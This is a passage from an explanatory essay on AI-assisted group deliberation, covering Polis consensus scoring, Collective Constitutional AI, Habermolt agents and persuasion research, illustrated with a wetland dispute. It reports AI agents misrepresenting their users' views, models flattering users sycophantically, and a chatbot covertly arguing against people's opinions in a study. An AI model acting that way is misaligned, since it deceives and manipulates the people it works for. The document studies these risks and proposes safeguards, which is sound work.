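They also acknowledge that the model predicting people's rankings may misread those who write in non-standard English, that participants may misrepresent their opinions to influence the result, and that communicating only through a mediator may prevent people from building trust and empathy. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* recommends using AI to strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. For the wetland panels, this could mean reading the draft aloud at a meeting and having someone from each side explain which reasons they accept.

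### Finding statements that opposing groups accept

Polis, an older online platform, looks for shared positions without writing a group statement. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, but can't reply to them. Software then sorts people who vote alike into opinion groups. To measure what it calls group-informed consensus, it calculates this fraction for each group and multiplies the results:

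(number agreeing + 1) / (number voting + 2)

The added numbers stop a few votes from producing an extreme result. If only one person in a group has voted, and she agreed, the fraction is 2/3 rather than 1. The scores below are for two groups of 50 in which everyone votes.

| Agree in the first group | Agree in the second group | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 85% | 41/52 × 46/52 = about 0.70 |
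| 50 | 10 | 60% | 51/52 × 11/52 = about 0.21 |
| 30 | 30 | 60% | 31/52 × 31/52 = about 0.36 |

The last two statements have equal support overall, but the one that divides the groups scores lower. A large majority in one group can't fully make up for opposition in the other.

The formula protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. Suppose everybody supports keeping the marsh except two tenants, who vote with the first group on most other questions. The score is 49/52 × 51/52, or about 0.92. Polis would rank the statement near the top, and nobody would learn about the damp unless one of the tenants submitted a statement about it.

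In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to choose values for a language model. Anthropic trained its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles for how they should behave. For this project, Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers selected statements with high group-informed consensus, combined similar ones, reworded them as principles and trained a model on them. About half of the ideas in these principles overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

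The participants could influence the model's principles without expertise in AI. But their votes showed only that people in different opinion groups would accept a principle, not that they had the same reasons for it. The researchers also had some influence when they merged and reworded the statements.

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to learn more about people's reasons in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Their method, moral graph elicitation, starts with a difficult request that someone might make to a chatbot, such as one for advice about an abortion. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI should respond and what it should pay attention to, then summarises the answer as a value. Participants then read about people who move from one value to another and judge whether those people have become wiser. These judgements form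 a graph whose arrows point to the values that participants consider wiser in that situation.

In the marsh case, one resident might want an adviser to protect people's property, and another might want it to make sure that nobody is put in danger for someone else's profit. If residents on both sides judge that the second value takes better account of what matters in the first, the authority learns more than it would from counting the votes on each side. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89 per cent considered the final graph fair, even if their own value hadn't been judged the wisest. But a language model helped write the values and the stories connecting them, and the participants couldn't question each other.

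Newer systems work directly with what people write. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) cites a method by Fish and colleagues that selects several statements to represent a population's written opinions in proportion. With five statements for 100 residents, each might represent about 20 people. No single statement has to suit everybody, but the authority must decide what to do when the five conflict.

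### Letting AI agents deliberate for people

Low and colleagues went further with Habermolt, a public website where AI agents take part in discussions on people's behalf. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written record of their views. It can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion, rank the proposed group statements and add its own. The website uses the Schulze method to choose the winning statement and recalculates the result when an agent's rankings change. Users can correct anything their agent writes, and a weekly email shows them the recent action that seems most likely to misrepresent them.

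By the time of the paper, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. The researchers used software to score how similar the opinions in each discussion were, with higher scores for more similar texts. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745 on average, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote by themselves began with the same phrase.

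A longer memory didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran outside the website, probably with a wider range of language models, were just as similar to one another. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' own assumptions replaced what the agents knew about their users, though their data can't confirm this. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete one may already have more unusual views.

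If the suspicion is correct, agents could agree because they are more alike than their users are. An organiser could check by interviewing some users about the topic before they see what their agents wrote.

Even a perfectly accurate agent wouldn't make its user part of a reasoned consensus. A user who doesn't know that a discussion is taking place can't have been convinced by its arguments. At best, the agents predict what their users would accept if they heard the same reasons. The agents' agreement is only a hypothesis, as Habermas said of discussions simulated by a social scientist.

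Low and colleagues also found a tension between representing the agents' opinions and giving policymakers something to act on. They compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges, and no method did best on both goals. This fits the wetland case, where "respect everyone's needs" is easy to accept but does not help someone decide whether to open a sluice.

### Showing where people disagree

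In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes that each draft include at least one criticism from a minority and a line naming any remaining conflict of values. A draft about the marsh might say that residents want to keep the lower streets dry but disagree about who should pay.

Under this proposal, people could also see which contributions seem to have influenced each part of the statement. To test a link, the software would remove a contribution and write the statement again. If the sentence about damp cottages disappears when the software removes the tenant's contribution, that contribution probably led to the sentence. Participants could challenge passages that misrepresented them, and people from underrepresented groups could make extra challenges. A human group would make the final decision and could veto the draft.

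This would restore some of the opportunity for challenge that the Habermas Machine lacks. It could also put the tenants at risk, because the landlord might identify them through a link from the point about damp to their contribution. An organiser could show the links only to an independent auditor, but other residents would then find it harder to check the draft. Zaghouani offers the design for others to test, so it isn't yet clear whether people would use the challenges or whether the links would be accurate.

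Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, worry about AI systems that agree too readily with their users. They want a system to admit the limits of its view, point out conflicts between values and change its position only when it has a reason to. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o (since replaced by newer models) both tended to follow the user's opinion and did poorly at revising their own on principled grounds.

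A flattering assistant could do harm before a group meets. If Ruth and Ellen each ask one to help write their opinions, it may tell both of them that they are right. Their opinions would be better written, but they would see less reason to listen to each other.

### The mediator's own influence

A mediator that writes clearly may also persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In written conversations, AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Much of the advantage seemed to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

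Persuading people with information is acceptable in itself. Panel A's members changed their minds because of flood records, and a mediator that found better records would help them. But if it presents forty claims in a few minutes, nobody has time to check them. A group could then agree because its members ran out of questions, or because they assumed that so many facts must be right. Slowing the mediator down would help preserve members' equal chance to challenge its claims.

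*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) finds that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it is meant to persuade them. The researchers rated 95.7 per cent of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so the disclosure wasn't mainly protecting people from falsehoods. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm had written the statements. Organisers should also tell participants that the algorithm was trained to win their endorsement, which gives them a reason to look for disagreements it has smoothed over.

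A mediator with a hidden agenda would be more troubling. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot covertly argue against people's views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. After eight weeks, it had shifted their attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, and the true effect could have been close to zero. A single open conversation on the subject had about ten times the effect.

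This is reassuring about occasional hints in everyday use, but less so about a mediator. Panel members pay close attention to a text about the question they have to decide, and the organiser then asks them to endorse it. Small shifts can also matter more on a panel, because in a group split three to two, one person changing sides reverses the majority.

The river authority could look for this influence by giving the same written opinions to two mediators from different companies. If one draft emphasises floods and the other farm incomes, members can see that the emphasis didn't come only from them. Similar drafts would be weaker evidence of neutrality, since the two models may have learned the same habits from much the same texts. Either way, the members could discuss the drafts face to face, strike out any reason they don't accept and vote privately on what remains.
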